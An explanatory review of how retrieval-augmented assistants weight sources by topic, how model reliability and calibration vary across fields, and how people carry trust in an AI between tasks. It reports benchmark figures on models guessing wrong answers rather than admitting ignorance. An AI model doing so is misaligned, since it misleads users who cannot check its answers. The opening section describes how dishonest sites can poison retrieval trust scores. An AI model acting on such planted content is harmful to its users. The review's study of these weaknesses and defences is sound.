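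Dishonest sites can also exploit global trust. A site that publishes 180 true statements about capital cities and 20 false ones about a dietary supplement is 90% reliable overall. Its claims about the supplement get a weight of 2.20, the same as A's, although all of them are false. Separate scores for each topic would reveal this once someone had checked some of the medical claims. The owner could respond by adding easy medical facts, such as the number of chambers in the heart, so a careful scorer would give little credit for claims that nearly every source gets right. Hwang and colleagues mention a more sudden version of the problem, in which a hacker takes over a reliable account. Because RA-RAG computes its weights in advance, the account would keep its high weight until the next update.

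### Source types, links, agreement and coverage

Several designs from 2026 weight sources by something other than their records of accuracy. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes the simplest, which multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a prior, a number that depends on the type of source. A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.5 and a prior of 0.9, which scores 0.45.

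In a test on 120 health documents, the new ranking raised precision at 5, the share of the top five results that are relevant, from 0.48 to 0.72. But the evaluation used only ten questions and no significance test, and it counted a document as relevant if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was correct. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading medical claims. These made up 32% of the top-five results under the ordinary ranking and 28% under the new one, and for two questions the new ranking returned more of them. All ten were honestly labelled as written by an AI or an ordinary user, so the test did not cover false documents mislabelled as "peer-reviewed", which the weights would favour.

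MIRAGE (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a defence against false documents, also uses priors that its designers set by hand, but derives them from the web address.

| Type of source | Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Eletter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | – |
| Encyclopedia or wiki | – | 0.90 |
| Government | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Major or established news | 0.75 | 0.70 |
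| Organisation | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Blog | 0.50 | – |
| Commercial site | – | 0.50 |
| Ordinary users or forums | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | – |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Both columns are educated guesses. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose theirs with health in mind, so they are a rough form of topic-specific trust. A government page may deserve 0.90 on vaccines but much less on the government's own performance. MIRAGE uses the same priors for every subject. Its rule for reference works matches addresses that contain "wiki", so a fan wiki about a video game would get the same 0.90 as Wikipedia.

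MIRAGE relies mainly on agreement. It splits the retrieved passages into sentences and uses a language program to find which sentences from different passages support or contradict each other. A claim's score is

ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × site prior + 0.3 × similarity to the question

The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to a claim's score, while moving from the least trusted type of site to the most trusted adds 0.35. Ignoring similarity, a forum post with one supporting claim scores 0.79 and a Wikipedia sentence with none scores 0.45. MIRAGE then drops claims that conflict with the rest. If the remaining claims come from a single site, or almost all the links between them are contradictions, it discards the documents and has the model answer from memory.

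To test MIRAGE, Eletter and colleagues had a model rewrite passages to contain errors. When half the passages were false, GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score was 53.9 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and 83.4 with MIRAGE. When all were false, MIRAGE rejected them every time, and GPT-4o-mini scored 78.0, compared with 39.9 with ordinary RAG and 75.9 with no documents. MIRAGE's advantage over ordinary RAG in that case therefore came from ignoring bad evidence rather than weighing it.

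Agreement between sources is useful because an assistant can check it for a specific claim without knowing each source's record on the topic. But the model rewrote each passage separately, so the errors were likely to contradict one another. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may trust a falsehood that several sites repeat, and the site priors are too weak to prevent this.

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five language models to judge the authority of websites and compared the answers with the sites' PageRank scores, which they used as a measure of reputation. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank. Showing the models text from the pages as well usually made their rankings worse.

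Yao and colleagues then gave the models 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web documents for each. In one condition, a model scored the documents' web addresses for authority without considering the question, and only the highest-scoring documents were used for the answer. With three documents, the five models averaged 70% correct. They averaged 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when they chose documents by relevance, 58% by usefulness and 55% with no filter.

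This is fairly strong evidence that global trust can be much better than no trust. But Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which obscure sites often mislead people, and a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. They also didn't test a topic-specific filter. They acknowledge that a respected academic blog may be more authoritative on its subject than a news aggregator with a higher PageRank. Popular sites can also be inaccurate, as the gossip sites in Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* study were.

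*W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these four designs that changes a source's weight with the subject of the request. It was built for writing business documents from several collections, such as scientific papers, regulations and news. It compares the topics in the request with the topics in each collection. This overlap makes up 70% of a collection's score, and the rest comes from the collection's size and a bonus for matching a broad category. The scores determine how much text the model reads from each collection.

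In Dhulipala and colleagues' tests, W-RAG met about twice as many of the requirements for each document as ordinary RAG. For healthcare policies, the score rose from 25% to 55%. The requirements tested whether the draft was complete, not whether its statements were true.

A source can closely match a question's topic and still be wrong about it. A collection of articles claiming that vitamin C cures cancer would overlap almost perfectly with a question about vitamin C and cancer, so treating topical overlap as a measure of trust would reward specialised misinformation. RA-RAG's accuracy fell when it ignored relevance, however, so an assistant should still use overlap to decide which sources to consult and which part of their record to look up.

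### What language models do with sources on their own

A language model has to choose between conflicting documents even when it has no explicit weights for them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, buildings and events were fictional, so the models couldn't have remembered the answer. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the models' probabilities changed.

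The models generally preferred information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

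It's less clear whether the models matched the source to the question. The government agencies suited the facts in dispute (a civil registry for facts about a person, for instance), so the models may have favored them partly for their relevant expertise rather than their status. Between two newspapers, most models slightly preferred one from the same place as the person or building in question, which is a sensible kind of matching.

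A model's stated preferences between sources don't always match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict.

Endorsements from higher-ranking people also have more influence on models' answers. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying which answer a certain person thought was right. One small DeepSeek model answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a board-certified physician did. The physician's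 wrong endorsement also made the model more confident. A correct endorsement from the physician raised its accuracy by 38 points.

A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to follow a physician rather than a student on a medical question. It would have much less reason to follow the physician on contract law, but the experiment doesn't test this, because the endorsers in law and medicine all came from the question's own field. The algebra endorsers were professors or students with no stated subject, and the models changed their answers most often in algebra. That may only be because the questions were hard, as all but one of the models got less than a third of them right unaided.

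The same study found some evidence that models treat expertise as a general quality. Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers in the styles of a professor and a high-school student, without saying who had written them, and measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two styles. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity, endorsers with impressive titles misled it less easily. An expert's style and an expert's title therefore seem to have overlapping effects inside the model. If so, a document written in a scholarly style could gain undeserved trust on any topic.

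A more direct test would have a cardiologist and a tax lawyer of equal standing disagree on both medical and tax questions, to see whether the model favors the cardiologist on the medical questions and the lawyer on the tax questions. It would also be worth running this test on the best current models, since both studies used much weaker open models.

### Curated collections and the open web

Developers can avoid much of this weighing by choosing the documents in advance. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with searching the open web. The study looked at Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, before it relaunched ahead of a referendum on resuming membership talks. A Google Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once using about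 670 expert articles written between 2011 and 2013 and once using the web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed the answers.

Reviewers found that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the answers from the collection. When the collection had too little material, the assistant usually said so instead of guessing. This is a clear example of topic-specific trust, because the assistant used articles that editors had approved for one subject and mostly didn't answer beyond what those articles covered. Among the answers that addressed the question, reviewers thought 87% of those from the collection were publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web.

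Reviewers marked at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers. They marked sources in 6% of the answers from the collection, but the comparison isn't fair because reviewers could mark those articles only as outdated. Web answers with bad sources weren't significantly worse written or less relevant to the question than the others, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from the prose.

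A single score for each site would sometimes have been misleading. Vísir is a mainstream news site, and every time a reviewer marked it as untrustworthy, the page was an opinion piece by a member of the public, not the newsroom's reporting. Wikipedia's editors similarly distinguish Rolling Stone's journalism from its Culture Council.

The two approaches can also be combined. Reviewers noticed that web answers sometimes did not use a better article in Evrópuvefur's own archive. The researchers had deliberately left the archive out of the model's guidance on web sources. Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the archive in the live service, so that the assistant can use approved articles where they exist and the web for everything else.

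Telling the model which sources to prefer had little effect. The web search instructions included a list of trusted sites, but in a separate experiment this list raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The way citations were collected may have mattered more. In the main study, the web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the separate experiment, which used a nearly identical prompt but collected citations in a different format, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Developers who want to use topic weights would therefore probably do better to build them into the search or the voting than to describe them in a prompt.

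Someone also has to decide what the weights should be. Einarsson and colleagues point out that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body, and they question whether AI providers should judge sources at all. A separate list for each topic would require many more judgments, although each would be easier to check against evidence than a judgment of a whole site. Einarsson and colleagues discuss two ways to spread this power. Independent experts could label sources, or users could choose, before asking a question, which sites an assistant may search, though few mainstream assistants offer that choice.

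## How much the reliability of AI models differs by topic

Even when an assistant weighs its sources well, the language model that writes the answer can add errors. It may fill gaps with information from its training data, which may cover some subjects far more fully than others. A user can give each model one overall level of trust if these differences are small, but that level will be wrong on most topics if they are large.

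### AA-Omniscience

One direct test of this is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The test covers 89 subtopics, including taxation, according to Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

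OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer from memory, without documents or search tools, and their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct (accurate but not at the right level of detail), incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers with each grade,

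accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of questions the model got wrong divided by the number it didn't get right, including those it partially answered or declined. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, gives 5 partial answers and declines 25, its accuracy is 40%, its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, and its index is 10. The hallucination rate isn't the chance that an answer is false. In this example the model gave 75 answers, and 30 of them, or 40%, were wrong.

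In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly, 39% against Claude's 36%, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining.

Models from three companies led different fields. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was best in business, and xAI's Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues concluded that people who need accurate facts should choose a model based on their subject rather than the model's overall score.

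That advice is reasonable, but the results support it less firmly than the list of winners suggests. If the questions were evenly split, each field had about 1,000, and the chance selection of questions could easily move a model's index by two or three points. The leading models were within five points of one another overall, so some of them may have won a field by chance. Jackson and colleagues also scaled the results separately in each field, from the worst model to the best, so the scores show which model leads on law but not whether that model is more reliable on law than on health.

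Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the questions, to keep developers from training on the rest, so anyone else who repeats the comparison has about 100 questions per field and 14 per topic. With 100 questions, the index is uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction. Jackson and colleagues warn that this public sample is large enough for overall scores but too small for conclusions about a field or topic.

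### Newer results by field

The benchmark has since changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The company removed the published questions and those that had become too easy for models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at the end of October 2026 with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best models have improved a great deal, even on harder questions. But the company still scales each field separately, so the scores don't show whether the models' reliability has also become more even across fields.

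Other tests from late 2026 do find differences between fields. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports a test in which models interpret scientific images, such as photographs of gels used to separate proteins. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, 64%, but led in only three of the eight fields. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because there were only 161 tasks, or about 20 per field, which makes a score in one field uncertain by about 11 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% overall, and several other models were close behind. Even if these models were all equally good in every field, none would be likely to lead in all eight.

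Results on software engineering are harder to attribute to chance. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one ability scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* calculated separate scores for the two fields. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, but called it bad at software engineering. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also found GPT-6.2 Astra strong in science but no better than GPT-6 Astra at coding.

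The best models therefore still perform better in some fields than in others. But most of the new evidence is about how well they carry out tasks, often with tools. A model can be mediocre at repairing software and still be right about nearly every fact it states about programming languages.

### Is guessing a habit?

Models also differ in how often they guess, and these differences are enormous.

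| Model | Guessing rate | Reasoning effort | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | Maximum | 17 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | Maximum | Late October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | High | Late October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | High | Late October 2026 |

All four figures come from Artificial Analysis. The one for Opus 5.5 is from its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

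A model's accuracy equals (index/100 + guessing rate) / (1 + guessing rate). Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Of the questions each model answered, Opus got about one in five wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon. A user who can't check the answers may therefore do better with Carbon, even though it got fewer questions right.

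Much of this guessing looks like a general habit that comes from training. All the models get the same questions and the same instruction to admit ignorance, yet some guess far more than others. Jackson and colleagues point out that most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which rewards developers for training models to guess. Developers can also reduce the habit. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut guessing from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. Those figures come from the older version of the test, so they don't show that guessing rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

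A model's guessing rate also depends on its settings, so each rate describes the model only in the setting tested. In early 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed 46% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 60% with reasoning off and low effort. Kimi K2.5 instead guessed more with reasoning (65%) than without it (48%).

Two models with the same overall rate of 50% could differ by topic. One might guess on half of the questions it can't answer, whatever the field, while the other guesses on 20% of them in law and 80% in software engineering. The index for each field doesn't show this difference, because it combines knowledge and guessing in one score. A model that gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong scores 10, and so does a model that gets 15% right and 5% wrong.

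A very low overall guessing rate limits how high the rate can be in any one field. If a sixth of Gemini 4 Argon's missed questions are in law, its guessing rate on law can't be above 24%, even if it never guesses about anything else. But a model with an overall rate of 59% could be guessing on nearly everything it doesn't know in one field.

Someone would have to publish each model's guessing rate by field to settle the matter. The current test is big enough to estimate those rates. A model that misses 35% of the questions would have about 175 misses in a typical field, enough to estimate its guessing rate to within about 4 percentage points. In a single topic it would have only about 25 misses, and the estimate would be uncertain by 10 points either way.

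### The case for one general ability

Several studies suggest that topics matter less than all this implies, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain such correlations between test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied it to 591 models and 12 tests. They found positive correlations throughout and a strong general factor, much as psychologists do with human intelligence tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a related method and found that a single dimension captured about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores and three dimensions captured about 97%.

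The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this regularity. Ho and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks. It also implies that a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark, but Lee found otherwise for GPT-6 Astra in software engineering.

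Some evidence also points to more than one ability. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted better than one. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) found a large general component and a second one that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Claude models tended to be better at working as agents and weaker at mathematics and vision than their general ability would suggest. Burnham also raises the possibility that the general component exists because developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once. In that case, it might not extend to a topic that no developer has worked on.

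A strong general factor is in any case compatible with large differences between topics within one model. Suppose three models have these accuracies:

| | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% |
| Model C | 60% | 90% |

The models' scores in law and mathematics are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation between models. Yet every model scores 30 points lower in law. Factor analysis can't show this gap because it uses correlations, which don't change if you add 30 points to every model's score on one test. The general factor shows that C is the best model for either subject, but if you assumed that C's average of 75% applied to every topic, you would trust it far too much on law.

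The strength of the factor also depends on which models you include. Suppose that, after adjusting for topic difficulty, each model's reliability varies by 5 points around its own average. If the averages vary by 20 points, as they might in a sample that runs from tiny models to the best ones, the formula for carry-over gives a correlation between topics of 400 / 425, or 0.94. If you include only leading models, whose averages might vary by 3 points, the correlation drops to 9 / 34, or 0.26, even though each model's reliability still varies by 5 points around its average.

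The leading models have similar ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the top one would beat the fourth in about 53% of votes. People choosing among models this closely rated have more reason to look at results for their own topic than the studies of hundreds of models suggest.

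A high general score doesn't guarantee good work on a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### CAIMIRA

A statistical model can keep the mathematics of a single scale while allowing several skills. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CAIMIRA, using more than 300,000 answers to quiz questions from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The model gives each person or system a score on each of five skills, which the researchers interpreted after fitting it. One is recall of scientific facts, and another is working out an answer from indirect clues.

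From a question's text, CAIMIRA estimates how relevant each skill is and how difficult the question is on that skill. The relevances add up to 1. If s is the answerer's skill, d the difficulty and r the relevance, the chance of a correct answer is

σ(r₁(s₁ − d₁) + r₂(s₂ − d₂) + …)

For example, a system might score 2 on history and 0 on science, and a question might have a difficulty of 1 on both. If the question's relevance is 0.8 for history and 0.2 for science, the weighted sum of skill minus difficulty is 0.8 × (2 − 1) + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.6, and the chance of a correct answer is 65%. If the relevances are swapped, the chance is 35%. With only one overall skill, the system would have a 50% chance in both cases.

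Gor and colleagues found that people were better than the AI systems when a question required reasoning from indirect clues, while the strongest language models were better at retrieving a clearly specified fact. Those models included GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date, so the comparison with people may no longer hold. The method is still useful because it can predict performance on a new question without first assigning the question to one topic. However, it assumes that skills add up, so that a system with high scores on medicine and law should do well on a question that needs both. The patent case described earlier shows that this assumption can fail.

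### When good calibration hides errors

Even when a model states how confident it is in an answer, users may still need to decide how much to trust it on each topic. Stated confidence could replace those separate judgments if it matched the model's accuracy on each topic, but a model can be perfectly calibrated overall and miscalibrated on every topic.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in every claim it makes about history and tax law, but 98% of the history claims and 82% of the tax claims are true. If it makes equally many claims about each topic, 90% of them are true overall. The model will then appear well calibrated on a test that doesn't separate the topics, even though its tax claims are false nine times as often as its history claims.

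Checking a model's calibration on each topic takes even more data than checking its accuracy. If the model were right about 90% of the tax claims it made with 90% confidence, a sample of 56 such claims would usually come within 4 points of that figure, so a result of 82% would be suspicious. Repeating this check at ten levels of confidence on each of 42 topics would take more than 23,000 claims. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions on which models state their confidence in each answer, would supply an average of fewer than three questions for each combination of topic and confidence level.

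### Recalibrating from a few examples

The usual way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling, which makes all its probabilities more extreme or all less extreme by the same factor. It can't correct the model's confidence on both history and tax, because confidence needs to rise on one topic and fall on the other.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a second language model to make a separate correction for each topic:

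1. They started with questions from many subjects, along with the first model's answers, its confidence in them and the correct answers.
2. They mixed the subjects in different proportions to create many artificial topics.
3. For each mixture, they calculated a curve showing how often the first model was right when its confidence was above any given level.
4. They trained the second model to predict this curve from a handful of questions, without seeing the correct answers.
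5. Given a few questions from a new topic, the second model predicts a curve for it. This gives a corrected confidence, or a level below which the first model should decline to answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the method reduced the calibration error of Google's PaLM 2-Large by 16% compared with temperature scaling. The improvement is modest, but the method needs no checked answers from the new topic.

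In effect, the correction gives each topic a prior based on similar topics. If the first model was overconfident on questions like tax law in training, the correction lowers its confidence on new questions that resemble them. The correction will probably do worse on a topic unlike anything in training, or one where the first model is unusually good for a reason that doesn't show in the questions. Once someone has checked some answers on the new topic, partial pooling could combine those results with the predicted curve.

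### Multicalibration

Recalibrating one topic at a time is awkward when topics overlap. A question about whether an insurer must pay for a drug belongs to medicine and to law, and it may also belong to a group such as questions in Spanish. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, proposed requiring good calibration on many overlapping groups at once. For every group g on the list and every level of confidence v,

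|P(correct | confidence is v and the question is in g) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, such as 0.02. Groups too small to measure are exempt. A simple version of the algorithm works on a set of answers that someone has checked:

1. For each group and each level of confidence, compare the confidence with the share of answers that were right.
2. If the difference is above the tolerance anywhere, change the confidence for those answers to the observed share.
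3. Check all the groups again, since the change may have upset another group that shares some of the same questions.
4. Stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

The process has to end because each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of answers it affects times the square of the gap. In the earlier example, moving the tax claims from 90% to 82% reduces the error by 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0032. Moving the history claims to 98% reduces it by the same amount, so the total falls from 0.0900 to 0.0836. Squared error can't go below zero, so only a limited number of corrections of at least a given size are possible.

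Multicalibration depends on which groups are listed. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a set of answers about law. Three quarters of the questions need only law, and it gets 95% of those right. The rest also need medicine, and it gets 75% of those right. Its overall accuracy on law is therefore 90%, which matches its confidence. If the same is true of its medical answers, the model is perfectly calibrated on law and on medicine but badly overconfident on questions that need both. Multicalibration fixes this only if "law and medicine" is listed as a separate group.

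*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways to make the list of groups automatically for language models. One groups questions and answers that are close in meaning. The other has the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, and each question defines a group. With many groups, the algorithm can correct for flukes in the checked answers, so the paper also presents versions that are less prone to this. On several sets of questions, these methods gave substantially better confidence scores than existing ones, especially within groups.

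Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found that the extra work is often unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, they compared many kinds of machine-learning models, and those with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated on the groups too. Multicalibration helped mainly with models that were badly calibrated to begin with, and with large language and vision models. An example like history and tax law illustrates a possible problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

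None of these methods helps much if a model's confidence barely depends on whether it is right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions from five medical specialties. Even GPT-4o, the model with the biggest difference, was on average only about 5 percentage points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Recalibrating such a model within each specialty would give nearly every answer in a specialty the same confidence, close to the model's accuracy in that specialty. The model would be better calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a doctor decide which of its answers on surgery to check.

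## How people carry trust in an AI from one task to another

Most people will never look up an assistant's accuracy on each topic. They judge it by the answers they have seen, and when they ask about something new, they have to decide how far to rely on that judgment. Someone whose assistant has just corrected an essay well may then trust its plan for a weekend in Lisbon. Crichton thought newspaper readers carry too little of their judgment of the paper from one page to the next. Several researchers now worry that AI users carry over too much from one task to another, but this is hard to show.

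### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) most directly tested how people carry trust in an AI from one task to another, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 American adults work with one simulated assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the researchers varied the task order so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

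For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right. They also gave this estimate before each task began, so the researchers could compare a participant's belief at the end of one task with their belief at the start of the next.

People whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task about 3 points higher. A simpler regression that pooled all the observations put the difference at 4.3 points. Biswas and colleagues conclude that users form a global expectation of an AI and carry it from task to task.

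Personality may explain some of this. The researchers also measured people's general willingness to trust automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with starting beliefs about 8 points higher. Trusting people will tend to end one task and begin the next with high beliefs, even if nothing carries over. The main analysis only partly removes such differences. Controlling for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking hardly changed the result, but that check did not control for willingness to trust automation.

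Two checks in the paper's appendix help to separate carry-over from personality.

| What differs by 10 points | Difference in starting belief on the next task |
|---|---|
| Belief at the end of the previous task (main analysis) | 3.0 points |
| Belief at the end of the previous task (pooled regression) | 4.3 points |
| Belief at the end of the previous task (comparing each person only with themselves) | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
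| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 points |

The third row removes the effect of personality completely, and nearly all the carry-over disappears. But this estimate is probably too low. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a high belief too, yet their start on the third task will look low by comparison. With only two starting beliefs per person, this pulls the estimate down.

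The last row is better evidence because the tasks came in random order, so the AI's accuracy on the previous task was unrelated to anyone's personality. When that accuracy was 90% rather than 30%, people's starting belief on the next task was 5.3 points higher. This effect is small, but the carry-over per point of belief is larger if people's beliefs changed less than the accuracy did. For example, if the 60-point difference in accuracy changed their final beliefs by 30 points, the carry-over would be 5.3 / 30, or 0.18. The estimate is also reduced because everyone had seen both other tasks by the third one, so only the order of those two could differ. Some trust evidently carried over, though perhaps less than 0.3 points per point of belief.

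Within each task, people changed their beliefs about the AI more slowly than they had said they would. Before starting, they reported how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 60% and would move to 64% after a right answer has, in effect, a prior with the weight of nine answers, since (0.6 × 9 + 1) / 10 = 64%. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to calculate how far each person should move after each real answer under Bayes' rule. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far (0.52 of the Bayesian step).

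People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them. But by the study's estimates, the 3 extra points that carried over would raise the odds of delegating by only about 5%.

### Would a rational user start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational. Their benchmark is a user who sets aside beliefs from one task when starting an unrelated one. This benchmark is right only if the user is sure that the AI's accuracy on the first task is no evidence about its accuracy on the second.

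The carry-over formula gives a different benchmark. A user who expects a correlation of 0.3 between the two tasks, and an equal spread on both, should raise their estimate for travel by 3 points when their estimate for grammar rises by 10. That is almost exactly the carry-over in the main analysis. The study didn't ask participants what correlation they expected, so this is an argument about the benchmark rather than a finding of the study.

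The participants could reasonably expect a correlation of 0.3, even though grammar and travel planning have little in common, because they didn't know how good the AI was. In the earlier example, the correlation between topics was 0.26 among leading models and 0.94 among models of all sizes, so 0.3 is near the low end of that range.

Carrying trust over did make people's predictions worse in this experiment. For people who began with the 90% task, the remaining two averaged 45%, and for those who began with the 30% task, they averaged 75%. So the better the AI did on the first task, the worse it did on average on the other two. But only the researchers, who had arranged the tasks this way, knew that, so it could still be reasonable for participants to carry their trust over.

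*Mind the Gap!* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, applies a similar standard to another experiment. People could delegate two independent prediction tasks to an AI that was better at them than they were. When the experimenters made the AI err on one task, people trusted it less on the other and delegated less. *Mind the Gap!* calls this an error. But an AI's accuracy on two tasks can be correlated even if the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the other.

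To show that people carry over too much trust, researchers would need participants to have had a chance to learn how accuracy on one task correlates with accuracy on another. For example, participants could work with dozens of assistants whose accuracy on grammar and travel is unrelated in one group and highly correlated in another. After that much experience, a carry-over of 0.3 would clearly be too much in the first group, but it would be too little in the second. Asking each person about travel both before and after the grammar task would also measure the change directly and control for personality.

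When people learn slowly, it is even harder to show that they carry too much trust from one task to another. If someone's trust in an AI on grammar has shifted only half as much as it should, then carrying over the right share of that shift will adjust their trust in it on travel too little.

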